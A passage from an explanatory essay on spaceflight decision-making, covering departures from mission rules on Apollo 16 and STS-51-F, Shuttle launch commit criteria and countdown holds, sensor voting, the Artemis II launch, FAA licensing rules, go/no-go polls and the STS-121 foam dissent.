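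The crew of Apollo 16 had much longer. On April 20, 1972, John Young and Charles Duke had separated from the command ship in their lunar module and were preparing to land. Ken Mattingly, alone in the command ship, was about to fire its main engine to make his orbit circular. The engine steered by swivelling its nozzle in two directions, and each direction had a primary and a backup circuit. When Mattingly tested the backup circuit for side-to-side (yaw) steering, the ship shook. AmericaSpace's *Billy Rubin and Typhoid Mary* (2017) compares the shaking to a train on a very rough track. In a transcript from the Apollo Flight Journal, Mattingly lists the power supplies and control modes he tried, all with the same result.

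The mission rules required all four circuits to be working before the burn, so he did not make it. The main engine was also the crew's way home. The rationale document for Apollo 14 had explained that if the command ship lost its backup for propulsion or guidance, the crew should use what they had left to rendezvous and go home "rather than commit to landing". While the lander was still in orbit with a nearly full tank, its descent engine could take them back to Earth, as it had on Apollo 13, if the main engine failed, but a landing would use up that fuel.

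Houston told the two spacecraft to come back together. Jim McDivitt managed the spacecraft programme and had been one of the officials who approved the Apollo 14 rules. According to *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, he told Kraft, by then director of the Houston centre, and Kraft's predecessor, Robert Gilruth, that the mission would probably have to end. They arranged to meet again in an hour. Meanwhile, engineers studied what the faulty circuit would do during a real burn. According to AmericaSpace's *A Couple Weeks Later* (2024), they concluded that the engine might shudder but Mattingly could still control the ship. Four hours after the trouble began, Houston told the crew that the landing could go ahead.

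Young and Duke landed about six hours late. Managers brought the crew home a day early, which shortened the time they depended on the engine. The primary circuit steered it without trouble for the rest of the mission, so the flight never tested the engineers' judgment about the backup.

They had decided that the crew still had a usable backup, not that landing without one was worth the risk. That made it easier to justify departing from the rule, because the reason for the rule was still satisfied. It also gave the engineers a specific claim to check, that the ship would stay controllable if the backup shook. Without the recorded rationale, they might have argued about whether four working circuits were too many to require.

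### STS-51-F: two sensors agree and are wrong

On July 29, 1985, the Space Shuttle *Challenger* lost one of its three main engines while climbing to orbit on mission STS-51-F. Each engine had a computer that could shut it down if a reading crossed a redline, a limit beyond which the engine might fail. NASA's *STS 51F National Space Transportation System Mission Report* records that 5 minutes 43 seconds after liftoff, both temperature readings for a high-pressure turbopump on engine 1 were above the redline. The computer shut the engine down, but the engine was healthy and both temperature sensors had failed.

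The Shuttle was high and fast enough to continue on two engines to a lower orbit than planned, an option called abort to orbit, which the programme had never used before. The crew also burned off some of the propellant for the smaller orbital engines to lighten the vehicle. At 8 minutes 12 seconds, Jenny Howard, who was monitoring the main engines in Houston, saw readings on a second engine start to go wrong in the same way, beginning with one of its temperature sensors. If the remaining sensor drifted over the redline too, the computer would shut down that engine, and the crew might have to attempt an emergency landing overseas or ditch in the ocean.

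Howard recommended switching off the automatic limits. The flight director, Cleon Lacefield, agreed. At 8 minutes 45 seconds, 33 seconds after the first bad reading, the astronaut who spoke to the crew told them to set the limits to "inhibit". Both engines kept running, *Challenger* reached orbit, and the crew landed on August 6 after almost eight days in space.

With the limits off, the computer could no longer stop an engine that was actually overheating, and a turbopump that broke apart could have destroyed the vehicle. Under NASA's later landing weather rule, Rule 4-64, even a blind landing was preferable to that risk. Howard was relying on a diagnosis she had half a minute to make. One engine had already shut down because of these sensors, and now another sensor of the same kind was failing.

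On Apollo, the precaution against a faulty instrument was to wait for a second, independent indication. The Shuttle's computer also had two readings, but they came from sensors of the same design, exposed to the same heat and vibration, so they were much less independent than they looked. A different kind of measurement, such as pump speed or engine pressure, would have been a better check on the temperature than another temperature sensor.

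The Apollo 14 rules also state that their limits are the actual limits of the vehicle, as best engineers knew them, with no allowance for instrument errors or data delays. Controllers had to allow for these themselves, which a computer that shut down engines at a redline could not do unless someone had programmed it to recognise a broken sensor.

### Telling a sound departure from a gamble

The Apollo 14 rules set conditions for departing from them. The flight director was to use his general power to act "after analysis of the flight", and the mission director, a more senior official, was to be told of any recommendation that would change a mission rule. The rule book also underlined limits that engineers had not yet confirmed, so that controllers could identify them.

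These provisions and the three departures described above suggest four questions to ask before setting a rule aside. Does anyone have evidence that the people who wrote the rule lacked? Is there time to analyse it? Is it clear who decides? Can the crew still get back to safety if the decision is wrong?

| Flight | New evidence | Time available | Who decided | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 6 | Schirra felt no liftoff | A second or two | Schirra | Eject later, if there was enough warning |
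| Apollo 16 | Analysis of how the backup circuit would behave | About four hours | Senior managers in Houston | Redock and go home on the lander's engine, until the landing used up its fuel |
| STS-51-F | Sensors on a second engine failing like those on the first | 33 seconds | The flight director, on Howard's advice | Turn the limits back on, if the pump was still intact |

Only Apollo 16 does well on all four, and even there the decision became irreversible once the lander started down. In the other two cases there was almost no time, but someone who knew the system well was in a position to act and had evidence that bore directly on the reason for the rule. The ejection rule was meant to save a crew from a rocket that had left the pad, and Schirra had good reason to think his had not. The engine limits were meant to stop an overheating pump, and Howard had good reason to think the fault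 was in the thermometers.

New evidence is the most important of the four. A crew can have plenty of time, a clear chain of command and a safe way home, but if they have learned nothing that the people who wrote the rule did not know, all they have is a stronger wish to continue. Suppose Shepard had carried on below 10,000 feet without radar. He was a very good pilot and had come a long way to land. But continuing would have been a gamble even if he had landed perfectly, because he would have known no more about his height than NASA had assumed when it wrote Rule 5-89, and he would have been using up the fuel and altitude he needed for a safe abort.

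The default decision also matters while people still disagree. On Apollo 16, the default was not to land unless the engineers could show that it was safe. If they had run out of time or failed to agree, Young and Duke would have gone home without landing. If the default had been to land unless somebody proved it dangerous, they would have landed despite the same uncertainty about the backup circuit.

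These stories are a biased sample. People like to retell departures from the rules that ended well, because they have a hero and a surprise. Those that end badly lead to accident investigations instead. When a crew follows a rule and nothing happens, there may be no story, even if following the rule was unnecessary. Apollo 13 is famous for improvisation in a situation the rules didn't cover, but managers also faced a fault that no rule covered on *Columbia* in 2003, and that crew died.

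Three good outcomes are also very little evidence. Suppose each of the three departures had a one in ten chance of killing the crew, far more than anyone would knowingly accept. There would still be about a 73 percent chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) that all three ended well.

Memory adds a further bias. More than twenty years after his flight, Mitchell told Jones that he could not swear to the accuracy of what he remembered. People who know that a decision worked may also remember being surer of it than they were. Memories of Apollo 14 can be checked against a recording with a time beside every call, but the main evidence of what Schirra felt during his second or two on the pad, and why he stayed, is his own account.

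## Launch commit criteria and the automatic countdown

Launch commit criteria set out what must be true before a rocket leaves the pad, where it is safer and, unlike a crew in flight, can usually wait. Bob Sieck, a longtime Shuttle launch director, said in a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare that a countdown had about 500 requirements, supported by thousands of measurements.

Under NASA's standards for commercial crews, the criteria are meant to "minimize the amount of real-time rationalization" when something unusual happens in a countdown. Sieck had seen the need for this in the "launch fever" that set in as liftoff approached. He thought the launch director's real job was to say no when everybody else wanted to go.

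### What a criterion contains

NASA's *Launch Commit Criteria and Background* lists the Shuttle's criteria, each in the same printed form. Criterion GSE-13, for example, covers the oxygen vent arm, which held a hood over the top of the Shuttle's external fuel tank on the pad. The arm had to swing clear before liftoff or the tank might hit it.

| Part of the form | Entry for the vent arm |
|---|---|
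| Measurements | Two switches that turn on when the arm is fully back, and a sensor for its angle |
| Limits | Switches on; angle no more than 2 degrees |
| Sensors that must agree | Two of the three |
| Period | From about 40 seconds to 31 seconds before liftoff |
| If the readings break the limits | Check the arm by television camera; continue if the hood completely overlaps a particular platform |
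| Background | The reasons for the limits and times, the possible consequences, and the likely causes of a bad reading |

The background note explains why these numbers were chosen. At two degrees, the arm was far enough back to miss the vehicle. The period began at 40 seconds so that the backup systems would have time to move the arm if the main ones failed. It ended at 31 seconds because, from then on, a mechanical lock and the hydraulics kept the arm from swinging out again. A similar criterion for the arm the crew boarded through ran until 10 seconds before liftoff, in case that arm extended by accident.

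Controllers needed the camera check on July 8, 2011, at the last Shuttle launch. The clock stopped at 31 seconds because no signal had confirmed that the vent arm was back and latched. According to AmericaSpace's *‘Atlantis, Go’* (2021), the launch window was five minutes and the team had three and a half minutes of hold time left. They turned a camera towards the arm and saw that it was clear. NASASpaceflight's *STS-135* (2011) reports that they resumed the count within the window. The form already specified what the camera had to show, so the team didn't have to work that out during the hold.

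Some limits took more work to derive. The surface wind criterion, GSE-24, has a different maximum for almost every wind direction, from 23 to 34 knots. A forecast of 30 knots was acceptable from the west but not from the north-east. Engineers had worked out separate limits for different parts of the vehicle and pad, and the criterion used the lowest for each direction. In a north-easterly wind, the boosters could have tolerated 34 knots, but the limit was 23 because the vent line on the external tank had to pull away at liftoff without breaking or striking anything. In a southerly wind, the boosters themselves set the limit, at 24 knots. The whole vehicle swayed when the main engines lit, and with the wind added, the booster casings still had to have 1.4 times the strength needed to avoid buckling.

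The wind criterion also depended on a forecast. During the planned hold at nine minutes, the weather officer told the launch director what wind to expect up to liftoff. If the forecast wind broke a limit, the launch was no-go even if the wind at the pad was calm at the time. The officer could revise the forecast until five minutes before liftoff. After that, according to the background note, there was no time left to forecast, and the team could only monitor the actual wind.

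### The last nine minutes

Countdown times such as "T minus nine minutes" refer to a clock that stops during planned holds. On a Shuttle mission to the space station, the clock could stand at nine minutes for almost an hour, a hold that Sieck compared to a timeout in a football game. The launch window for those missions was only five to ten minutes long. The launch director polled the team before the hold ended. An operator then typed in the liftoff time, and a program called the Ground Launch Sequencer took over. It sent commands to the vehicle and the pad, and compared measurements with their limits.

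The hold and cutoff rules in NASA's *Launch Commit Criteria and Background* list seven points where the clock could stop:

| Time left | Next step |
|---|---|
| 9 minutes | The Ground Launch Sequencer starts |
| 7 minutes 30 seconds | The crew's access arm swings back |
| 5 minutes | The orbiter's auxiliary power units start |
| 4 minutes | A last gas purge of the main engines begins |
| 2 minutes 55 seconds | The liquid oxygen tank comes up to pressure |
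| 1 minute 57 seconds | The liquid hydrogen tank comes up to pressure |
| 31 seconds | The orbiter's own computers take over the sequence |

Each point came just before a step that used something up or made it harder to turn back. Once the access arm had moved away, the crew could not climb out until it returned, although Sieck said it could return in under 30 seconds. At about five minutes, the pad's equipment began draining the lines that had filled the tank. The propellant near the engines then started to warm, and the engines were certified only for a narrow range of temperatures, so from then the team had about ten minutes to launch or scrub.

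Anyone on the launch team who saw a problem could ask the NASA Test Director, who managed the clock, for a hold. Three consoles also had hold switches, which stopped the count at the next hold point. To stop the count immediately, a controller asked the sequencer's operator for a cutoff. The count could resume where it had stopped after a hold, but a cutoff required the team to make the vehicle safe and return the count to at least 20 minutes before liftoff.

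No hold was possible in the last 31 seconds because the orbiter's computers were running a sequence that could not pause. During this sequence, the boosters' hydraulics and electronics came on and their nozzles went through a final steering check. If someone pressed a hold switch, the sequencer treated it as a cutoff, so using the wrong control in a hurry would still stop the launch.

The sequencer could stop the count automatically. NASA's *Ground Launch Sequencer Description Document* sorts many of the sequencer's checks into four classes, which expire with nine minutes, five minutes, 31 seconds and 10 seconds left in the count. If a pressure in the 31-second class went out of limits with six minutes left, the clock would run on to five minutes and stop there, giving engineers a minute to start on the problem before the count was affected. If the same pressure went out of limits with 20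 seconds left, the count would continue because that check had expired. A failure in the 10-second class at that moment would cause a *breakout*, in which the sequencer would abandon the count at once and send commands to make the vehicle safe.

While the sequencer was monitoring a measurement, controllers at the console responsible for it could not change its alarm settings, so they could not quietly loosen a limit they thought was too strict during the countdown. NASA also generated most of the sequencer's software automatically from the same listing that set out the checks. This reduced the chance that a programmer would misread a limit, but a mistake in the listing would be copied into the software.

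Sieck said that NASA would not waive a requirement in these last minutes, even if an engineer had a good explanation for the reading. Waivers belonged earlier, when people had time to examine the explanation. The camera check on the vent arm was consistent with this policy because it was an approved way of meeting the criterion.

### Engines shut down on the pad

With 10 seconds left, the ground computers sent a final "go" to the orbiter. Its computers started the three main engines a few seconds before the boosters. The computers could shut off the liquid-fuelled main engines but not the solid-fuel boosters, so they used those seconds to check the engines while bolts still held the vehicle to the pad. If all three were running properly, the computers fired the nuts on the bolts and lit the boosters.

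On June 26, 1984, the check stopped the first launch of the Shuttle *Discovery*, on mission STS-41-D. According to NASA, two engines lit but the third did not, so the computers shut down the two running engines four seconds before liftoff. AmericaSpace (2020) attributes the failure to a stuck valve. The displays briefly confused everyone because they did not show the third engine as shut down. It had never started, but an engine still burning on the pad would have been a disaster. An invisible hydrogen fire had also broken out. The pad's water sprays soaked the astronauts when they eventually climbed out.

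*Challenger*'s engines shut down three seconds before liftoff on July 12, 1985. The same crew, STS-51-F, lost an engine on the way to orbit 17 days later. Five such shutdowns on the pad occurred between June 1984 and August 1994, according to AmericaSpace's *‘Quiet as a Crypt’* (2014). The early crews had ejection seats, but NASA removed them as crews grew. After that, astronauts had little chance of escape until the boosters dropped away two minutes into the flight, so a bad engine was far easier to survive if the computers caught it on the pad.

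The fire under *Discovery* also showed that stopping a launch has its own dangers. The crew was sitting on a full tank of propellant, and somebody had to get them out and drain the tank.

### When waiting is worth the cost

The basic trade-off fits in one line. Let *p* be the probability that a suspected fault will destroy the vehicle, *L* the loss if it does, and *C* the cost of waiting. The team should hold when

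*p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose, for illustration, that losing a crew and vehicle counts as a $10 billion loss and that a one-day delay costs $1 million. The break-even chance of disaster is the second figure divided by the first, or 1 in 10,000. If a strange reading means a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the expected loss from launching is $10 million, ten times the cost of the delay, and the team should wait. If it means a 1 in 1,000,000 chance, the expected loss is $10,000, and the team should launch.

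The cost of waiting changes during the countdown. With hours left in the launch window, a ten-minute hold might cost $50,000. The threshold for stopping would then fall to 1 in 200,000, so the team should stop even for minor worries. Stopping after the engines light means inspecting them and preparing the vehicle again. If that costs $10 million, the threshold rises to 1 in 1,000. This is one reason to let some criteria expire as liftoff approaches. Another is that some faults can no longer do any harm.

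The formula assumes that waiting removes all the danger. Often it removes only part of it, so *p* should be the reduction in risk the team expects from the wait. Waiting can also add risk. Sieck pointed out that the longer a fuelled vehicle sits with everything running, the more likely something else is to go wrong. He sometimes had to persuade people that the weather was good enough and to stop hoping for better.

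In the early 1980s, managers were about to approve fuelling a Shuttle for launch when its tyre manufacturer sent a telegram. The company had found blemishes on tyres from the same batch as two of the orbiter's, and did not know whether the blemishes mattered. Nobody could reach the tyres at the pad, and changing them would have delayed the flight by a couple of months. Specialists spent about eight hours reviewing earlier test data and decided that the tyres were safe. Besides launching or rolling back, managers could have the problem studied for a few hours, which could change the estimate of *p* with little delay.

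The numbers are the weak point. Nobody has a good estimate of *p* for a reading they have never seen, and someone who badly wants to launch can usually find a reason to lower it. People also disagree about how to put a price on astronauts' lives, or whether to do so at all. Writing a launch criterion settles these questions before launch day.

### False alarms and voting

A criterion can also stop a launch when nothing is wrong. Suppose, again for illustration, that a countdown has 1,000 measurements, any of which can stop it, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm. The chance of no false alarms is 0.99999 to the power of 1,000, or about 99 percent, so false alarms would stop about 1 percent of sound launches. If each measurement had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, they would stop about 10 percent, and at 1 in 1,000 they would stop about 63 percent.

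Better sensors help, and so does combining readings from several sensors. On the Shuttle, "2 of 3" meant that the count could continue if at least two of three readings were good. In the table below, each sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm on a working system and the same chance of showing a good reading on a faulty one, and the errors are independent.

| Readings that must be good | Chance of stopping a sound launch | Chance of missing a real fault |
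|---|---|---|
| The only one | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 of 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 2 in 1,000 |
| 2 of 2 | About 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 2 of 3 | About 3 in 1,000,000 | About 3 in 1,000,000 |

With two sensors, the designer has to choose which mistake to avoid, but a third makes both rare. A thousand criteria with a single sensor each would stop 63 percent of sound launches, but two-of-three voting would reduce that to about 0.3 percent.

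These gains depend on the sensors failing independently, which the temperature sensors on STS-51-F did not. The two switches on the vent arm sat side by side on the same latch, so one patch of ice might have affected both. The third sensor measured the arm's angle. All three sent their readings along two separate electronic paths.

Engineers could also use the pattern of readings to identify a bad sensor. Nitrogen flowed through the compartment around the Shuttle's engines to keep explosive gases from building up, and two sensors measured its pressure at different places along the supply line. Engineers set the limits so that a real leak or blockage would push the reading in the duct out of range before the reading nearer the orbiter. If only the reading nearer the orbiter went out of range, they first suspected a faulty sensor.

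Even a good system will produce mostly false alarms if real faults are rare. Suppose that 1 launch in 500 has a real fault that the criteria would catch, and that false alarms stop 1 percent of the rest. In 50,000 launches there would be 100 real stops and about 500 false ones. A controller who assumed that an alarm was false would be right five times out of six, but it would still be unwise to launch. If one in ten of the real faults would have destroyed the vehicle, ignoring an alarm carries a 1 in 60 chance of disaster, far above the threshold of 1 in 10,000 in the earlier example. A team that has had five false alarms may find it hard to believe that the risk is so high.

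A system can also have a problem while its readings stay within their limits. Sieck had a second room of 150 to 200 senior engineers who compared each reading with that system's past behavior. If a voltage was within its limits but unlike any earlier one, they would ask why.

### The Artemis II countdown

NASA dealt with both a real fault and an apparently false reading on April 1, 2026, when it launched Artemis II, the first crewed flight to the Moon's vicinity in more than 50 years. The two-hour launch window opened at 6:24 p.m.

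In the late afternoon, the Eastern Range, which protects the public during launches from Florida, found a fault in its link to the flight termination system. Ground staff use this system to destroy a rocket that veers off course. NASA's *Artemis II Launch Day Updates* (2026) said the launch would be no-go unless engineers could be sure the system would work. The countdown continued, and IBTimes UK's *NASA Artemis II Delayed* quotes NASA's commentator, Derrol Nail, telling viewers that the range's no-go wasn't stopping it. The astronauts were already aboard and technicians were closing the hatches, which had to be done anyway.

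Engineers thought of a way to verify the link using equipment left over from the Shuttle programme (Baehr, 2026). By 5:15 p.m. they had fixed the fault and run a test to confirm the fix.

Next, one of two batteries in the launch abort system, which would pull the crew's capsule away from a failing rocket, appeared to be too warm. The team had to decide whether the battery or its sensor was at fault. Newsday reported that the count could not go past six minutes until they were confident in the batteries. SpacePolicyOnline reported that by 6:05 p.m. they had concluded the sensor was at fault. In its log, NASA wrote only that engineers "believed" it was an instrument problem. The public evidence for this decision is weaker than for the decision to rely on the termination link, which the team had tested first.

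The launch team extended the planned hold at 10 minutes to finish its preparations. The launch director polled the team, and the rocket lifted off at 6:35 p.m., 11 minutes into the window.

The last 10 minutes followed much the same pattern as on the Shuttle, with fewer options for holding as liftoff approached. At six minutes, the team could hold for as long as the launch window allowed. Between six minutes and 90 seconds, they could hold for up to three minutes before having to reset the clock to 10 minutes. After 90 seconds, any stop required that reset. Once the rocket's automatic sequencer had taken over, at about 30 seconds, a stop would have ended the attempt for the day.

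### Criteria required by law

NASA wrote these criteria for itself. Companies that launch rockets under a licence from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must also have them, under Part 450 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The FAA introduced Part 450 in March 2021 alongside its older rules, and has used it for all launch and re-entry licensing since March 2026. FAA (2026) lists SpaceX's Falcon 9, Rocket Lab's Electron and Blue Origin's New Shepard among the vehicles whose operators moved to Part 450 by the deadline.

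eCFR's *Safety Requirements*, the government's online text of the main safety rules, requires a company to "establish and observe flight commit criteria" for every launch. The criteria must cover each condition needed to keep public risk within legal limits, including the weather, clearing people from danger areas, the readiness of safety-critical systems, and the times when the vehicle might hit something in orbit. The company must check every criterion before the flight and be able to make the vehicle safe if the countdown stops. It must also name in advance who can call a hold, a go or no-go, or an abort, and record safety-critical communications during each countdown.

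The law limits the expected number of casualties from a launch to 1 in 10,000 for the public as a whole, excluding people in aircraft and workers at neighbouring sites. Launches at that limit would cause an average of one death or serious injury per 10,000 launches. For any one member of the public, the probability of death or serious injury from a launch must be no more than 1 in 1,000,000. A company cannot justify exceeding either limit by showing that a delay would be expensive.

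The company sets its own criteria from its safety analysis and submits the full list with its licence application. Under eCFR's *Terms and Conditions of a Vehicle Operator License*, it must conduct the launch as its application described. A company that ignored one of its criteria on launch day could therefore be breaching its licence, even if the launch succeeded.

These limits protect the public rather than the rocket or its cargo. A company can take a large risk with its own rocket over an empty ocean if the debris is unlikely to hurt anyone. The criteria that protect a customer's satellite are mostly up to the company and the customer.

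## How a go/no-go poll works

Launch commit criteria cover only the problems people foresaw and found a way to measure, so NASA also polls those responsible for the vehicle, the crew and the launch site before each major step. NASA makes several go/no-go decisions over the several weeks before a crewed launch, and more once the crew is in space.

### The decisions for Artemis II

| Date in 2026 | Who decided | What a "go" allowed |
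|---|---|---|
| March 12 | Flight readiness review | Preparations for a launch on April 1 |
| March 30 | Mission Management Team | The start of the countdown |
| April 1, 7:33 a.m. | Launch director | Filling the rocket's tanks |
| April 1, about 6:20 p.m. | Launch director, after polling her team | The last 10 minutes of the countdown |
| April 2 | Mission Management Team | The engine burn that sent the crew toward the Moon |

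At the readiness review, managers said "go" while the rocket was still in its assembly building. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Readiness Polls Go to Proceed Toward April Launch* (2026) said that the date depended on finishing the remaining work. During the review, Amit Kshatriya, NASA's associate administrator, asked whether anyone disagreed. KWBU's *Artemis II leaders unanimously vote to move forward with mission in April* (2026) quotes John Honeycutt, who chaired the Mission Management Team, as saying the room then "spent a little bit of quiet time" so that people could speak up. Nobody objected. A pause like this makes it easier to object, although someone with a half-formed worry may still keep quiet in a room full of colleagues who want to launch.

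The Artemis II team could vote "go" without first calculating that the danger was small. Honeycutt said the team was avoiding probabilities because it had so little data. He said about half of all flights by new rockets had succeeded, and he thought Artemis II's chances were much better than that. But he would not go as far as saying that only one such mission in 50 would fall short of its plan.

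The "go" for fuelling came almost 11 hours before the planned launch. On the Shuttle, Sieck wanted to hear about any unresolved problem before then, because filling the tank with very cold propellant strained the hardware, and the team could not recover the propellant that boiled off.

Launch director Charlie Blackwell-Thompson describes the final poll in NASA's podcast interview *Artemis II* (2025). The test director tells her that the launch team is ready and has no unresolved constraints. She then conducts her own poll and gives permission to begin the last 10 minutes of the countdown. In the April 1 poll, every answer was "go".

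The next day, NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 2* (2026) reported a "go" for a burn of 5 minutes 49 seconds. Until then, the crew had been testing their spacecraft in Earth orbit and could have come home early. For the first 36 hours after the burn, they could still have turned the spacecraft round and fired its engine to return. After that, it was probably safer to carry on around the Moon, as programme manager Howard Hu explained in *Artemis II Ready to Go on April 1, Weather Permitting* (2026). The day in orbit gave managers evidence about the life support system, which had never flown before, while the crew were still close to home.

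### A Shuttle poll, position by position

On the Shuttle, the final poll took place during the countdown hold at T-minus nine minutes. The NASA Test Director called the positions one by one over a voice link.

| Position | Area of responsibility |
|---|---|
| Orbiter test conductor | The orbiter |
| Tank and booster test conductor | The external tank and solid-fuel boosters |
| Payload test conductor | The cargo |
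| Launch processing system test conductor | The computers that ran the countdown |
| Flight director in Houston | Mission control and the flight rules |
| Merritt Island tracking station | Radio contact with the vehicle |
| Support test manager | Support services at the launch site |
| Safety console | Safety during the countdown |
| Shuttle project engineer | Engineering of the vehicle |
| Landing and recovery director | Preparations for a landing |
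| Superintendent of range operations | Public safety along the flight path |
| Mission commander | The crew |

Each answer could represent many people. Sieck said in his MIT OpenCourseWare lecture that about 150 people in the control room watched individual systems and reported to the test conductors. The test director passed the result to the launch director. The chair of the Mission Management Team and the engineering director, who spoke for the senior engineers in the support room, also told the launch director whether they had open problems. The launch director then polled Kennedy's managers and, if they agreed, told the test director to resume the count.

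NASA divided the decisions so that no two people would think they owned the same one. The launch director decided whether the weather was good enough to launch, and the flight director decided whether the winds were acceptable at the runway the crew would use if they had to turn back. Other people could argue about either decision but could not make it.

Sieck called a "go" a warranty. The person giving it vouched that the system worked and that they understood the requirements it had to meet. Each "go" relied on earlier sign-offs. A technician stamped a procedure to confirm that they had tightened a bolt, an inspector stamped it to confirm that they had seen this done, and an engineer signed for the test data. For years Sieck kept a quotation in his office saying that a person who delegates a responsibility still has all of it. He attributed it to Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's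 nuclear submarine programme.

The crew's answer was the least informative. Sieck said the launch team asked them as a formality, because astronauts would say yes unless they were putting out a fire in the cabin. On Artemis II, Reid Wiseman answered that his crew was "go for launch", Newsday reported.

A "no-go" stopped the countdown until someone dealt with the problem, which might mean explaining a reading, repairing something or calling off the launch attempt. If the discussion went beyond the controllers' written procedures, the Mission Management Team took it over so the controllers could keep watching their systems.

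The launch director could also scrub after everyone had said "go". Engineers sometimes proposed a way to wire around a failed piece of ground equipment, and Sieck had to judge whether they would give the same answer if they had another 24 hours to think. A few times he made them take the 24 hours, and people in the control room groaned. He used to wonder whether he would lose his job over it, but he never did.

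### What the roll call adds

In addition to the computers' checks, a roll call requires an answer from each named person. When a chairman only asks whether there are any objections, people can leave the room without having decided what they think. Wayne Hale, who managed the Shuttle programme in 2006, said at a news conference that people used to go out into the hall after a readiness review and admit that they had not understood why it was safe to fly (SpaceRef, *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)*, 2006). Someone who knows that their turn is coming has a reason to ask the question first. A poll doesn't help people who are not on the list, so it matters that anyone could stop the countdown.

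A poll also brings out worries that sensors can't detect. In the early 1980s, managers learned of the tyre maker's doubts about its own tyres because the orbiter's project manager brought the telegram to the meeting before fuelling.

Finally, everyone on the link hears every answer. A controller who has been wondering about someone else's problem learns that the person responsible for it now considers it resolved, and can speak up if that seems wrong. But someone who answers twelfth, after eleven people have said "go", is under pressure to say it too. NASA could reduce that pressure by collecting everyone's answers in writing before reading them out.

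### Five reviewers and one briefing

A unanimous poll is reassuring if the people in it have checked different things, or have checked the same thing separately. Suppose, for illustration, that five reviewers look for a fault and each has a 50 percent chance of finding it. If they work independently, the chance that all five miss it is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.031, or about 3 percent.

Now suppose there is a 30 percent chance that all five are relying on the same faulty briefing, in which case none of them will find the fault. The other 70 percent of the time they work independently, as before. The chance that they all miss it becomes

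0.3 + (0.7 × 0.031) = 0.32, or about 32 percent.

The panel is now ten times as likely to approve a faulty vehicle, but anyone listening to the poll would hear the same five "go" answers. Adding five more reviewers who read the same briefing lowers the chance of missing a fault only from 32 to 30 percent. If one of the original five instead ignores the briefing, works from the raw data and still finds half the faults, that chance falls to about 17 percent.

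Apollo 13's oxygen tank shows how a group can approve something because it is missing one fact. Sieck was on duty before the launch when his team could not drain the tank normally and decided to boil the oxygen off with the tank's heaters. The temperature gauge soon went past the top of its range, so he stopped the work and consulted the managers and the people who had built the tank. They told him not to worry, because a thermostat would turn the heaters off if the tank got too hot. But nobody had told them that the ground power supply was running at about twice the voltage for which they had certified the thermostat. The thermostat's contacts welded together, and the heaters stayed on for hours. The heat burned the insulation off wires inside the tank, and those wires sparked during the flight.

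Sieck had noticed something odd, stopped, and asked the right specialists, which is what a good poll is supposed to encourage. They honestly answered the question they thought he was asking. The voltage was in the written procedure, but the designer who had approved the work over an intercom from 1,500 miles away never reviewed the paperwork.

### STS-121: two no-gos and a launch

In June 2006 NASA was preparing *Discovery* for STS-121, the second Shuttle flight since foam from the external tank had fatally damaged *Columbia*. On the first, in July 2005, a piece of foam weighing about a pound had broken off a long ramp on the tank. NASA removed the long foam ramps but left 37 smaller "ice-frost ramps", which kept ice from forming on the brackets that held pipes and cables to the tank. Engineers had discovered that cracks could form under the thick foam of these smaller ramps, and they could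 not explain why larger pieces had not come off. A new ramp design had failed in a wind tunnel.

The heaviest piece known to have come off one of these ramps weighed about a tenth of a pound. Computer models indicated that pieces twice as heavy might break away and, in the worst case, damage the heat shield catastrophically. Engineers therefore rated the hazard "probable/catastrophic", and no Shuttle had flown before with a system in that category of unacceptable risk (Harwood, 2006, *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*).

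The safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, said the rating meant a 50-50 chance of a catastrophe over 100 flights (Harwood, 2006, *Griffin again defends launch decision on eve of liftoff*). If the risk was the same on every flight, that is about 1 in 145 per flight, and roughly 1 in 10 over the 16 or so flights left before the Shuttle's retirement.

At the end of the two-day readiness review, about 25 senior managers gave their answers, according to the Sun Journal. All said "go" except O'Connor and the chief engineer, Chris Scolese. The certificate they had to sign included the words "I concur with proceeding with this mission". Both men crossed out those words, signed, and added handwritten notes, according to the Los Angeles Times article *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*. Scolese wrote that he remained no-go because NASA might lose the vehicle, but that he would not appeal.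 O'Connor's note was similar.

They wanted NASA to redesign the ramps before flying, but they did not think the astronauts' lives were at unacceptable risk. Damage from foam would not stop the Shuttle from reaching orbit. The crew could then inspect it and, if they could not repair it, wait on the space station for more than 80 days for *Atlantis* to collect them. They said in a joint statement published by NASA (2006) that the agency was accepting the risk "with its eyes wide open".

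Another reason O'Connor said "no-go" was that he thought the risk was too great for the Shuttle programme to accept by itself, and he wanted the Administrator, Michael Griffin, to decide. Normally this would have required another meeting. But Griffin had sat through the review, so he heard the objection and accepted the risk there.

Griffin's first reason for launching was that the crew had options, and he said he would have had to think harder without them. He also did not believe the rating. He told reporters that the Shuttle had flown 114 times with these ramps and that they had never caused the loss of a vehicle. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even if the risk were 1 in 145 per flight, there would be about a 45 percent chance of 114 flights without such a loss. His better evidence was photographs of discarded tanks, which showed only small pieces missing from the ramps.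 None of those pieces had damaged a heat shield. Griffin conceded that the mismatch between the models and the flights was a "red flag" that NASA did not understand the foam well enough.

The rest of Griffin's case concerned the effects of a delay. NASA wanted daylight launches so that cameras could see the tank, and a delay of more than three or four months would have pushed the flight to the following spring. The space station was still unfinished and the Shuttle was due to retire in 2010, so Griffin feared that waiting would mean rushing half a dozen flights into the last year. Other managers were reluctant to make a second big change to the tank before flying the first, and a hurried new ramp might shed more foam than the old one. When asked whether he was playing the odds, Griffin said he was, and that taxpayers paid him to do it.

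The rescue was the weakest part of the plan. *Atlantis* would have had the same ramps, because there was no time to change them. The risks to the two Shuttles were therefore not independent, and multiplying 1 in 145 by itself, which gives about 1 in 21,000, would understate the odds that both would suffer catastrophic damage. If *Discovery* had been crippled, engineers would have had good reason to think the ramps were more dangerous than they had estimated, just as they needed to launch another crew with them. O'Connor agreed that this would be a tough call. In Malik (2006), *STS-121 Launch Dissent Stemmed From Risk to Shuttle, Not Astronauts*, he also pointed out that nine people on the station would put it under real stress and that they would not yet be home.

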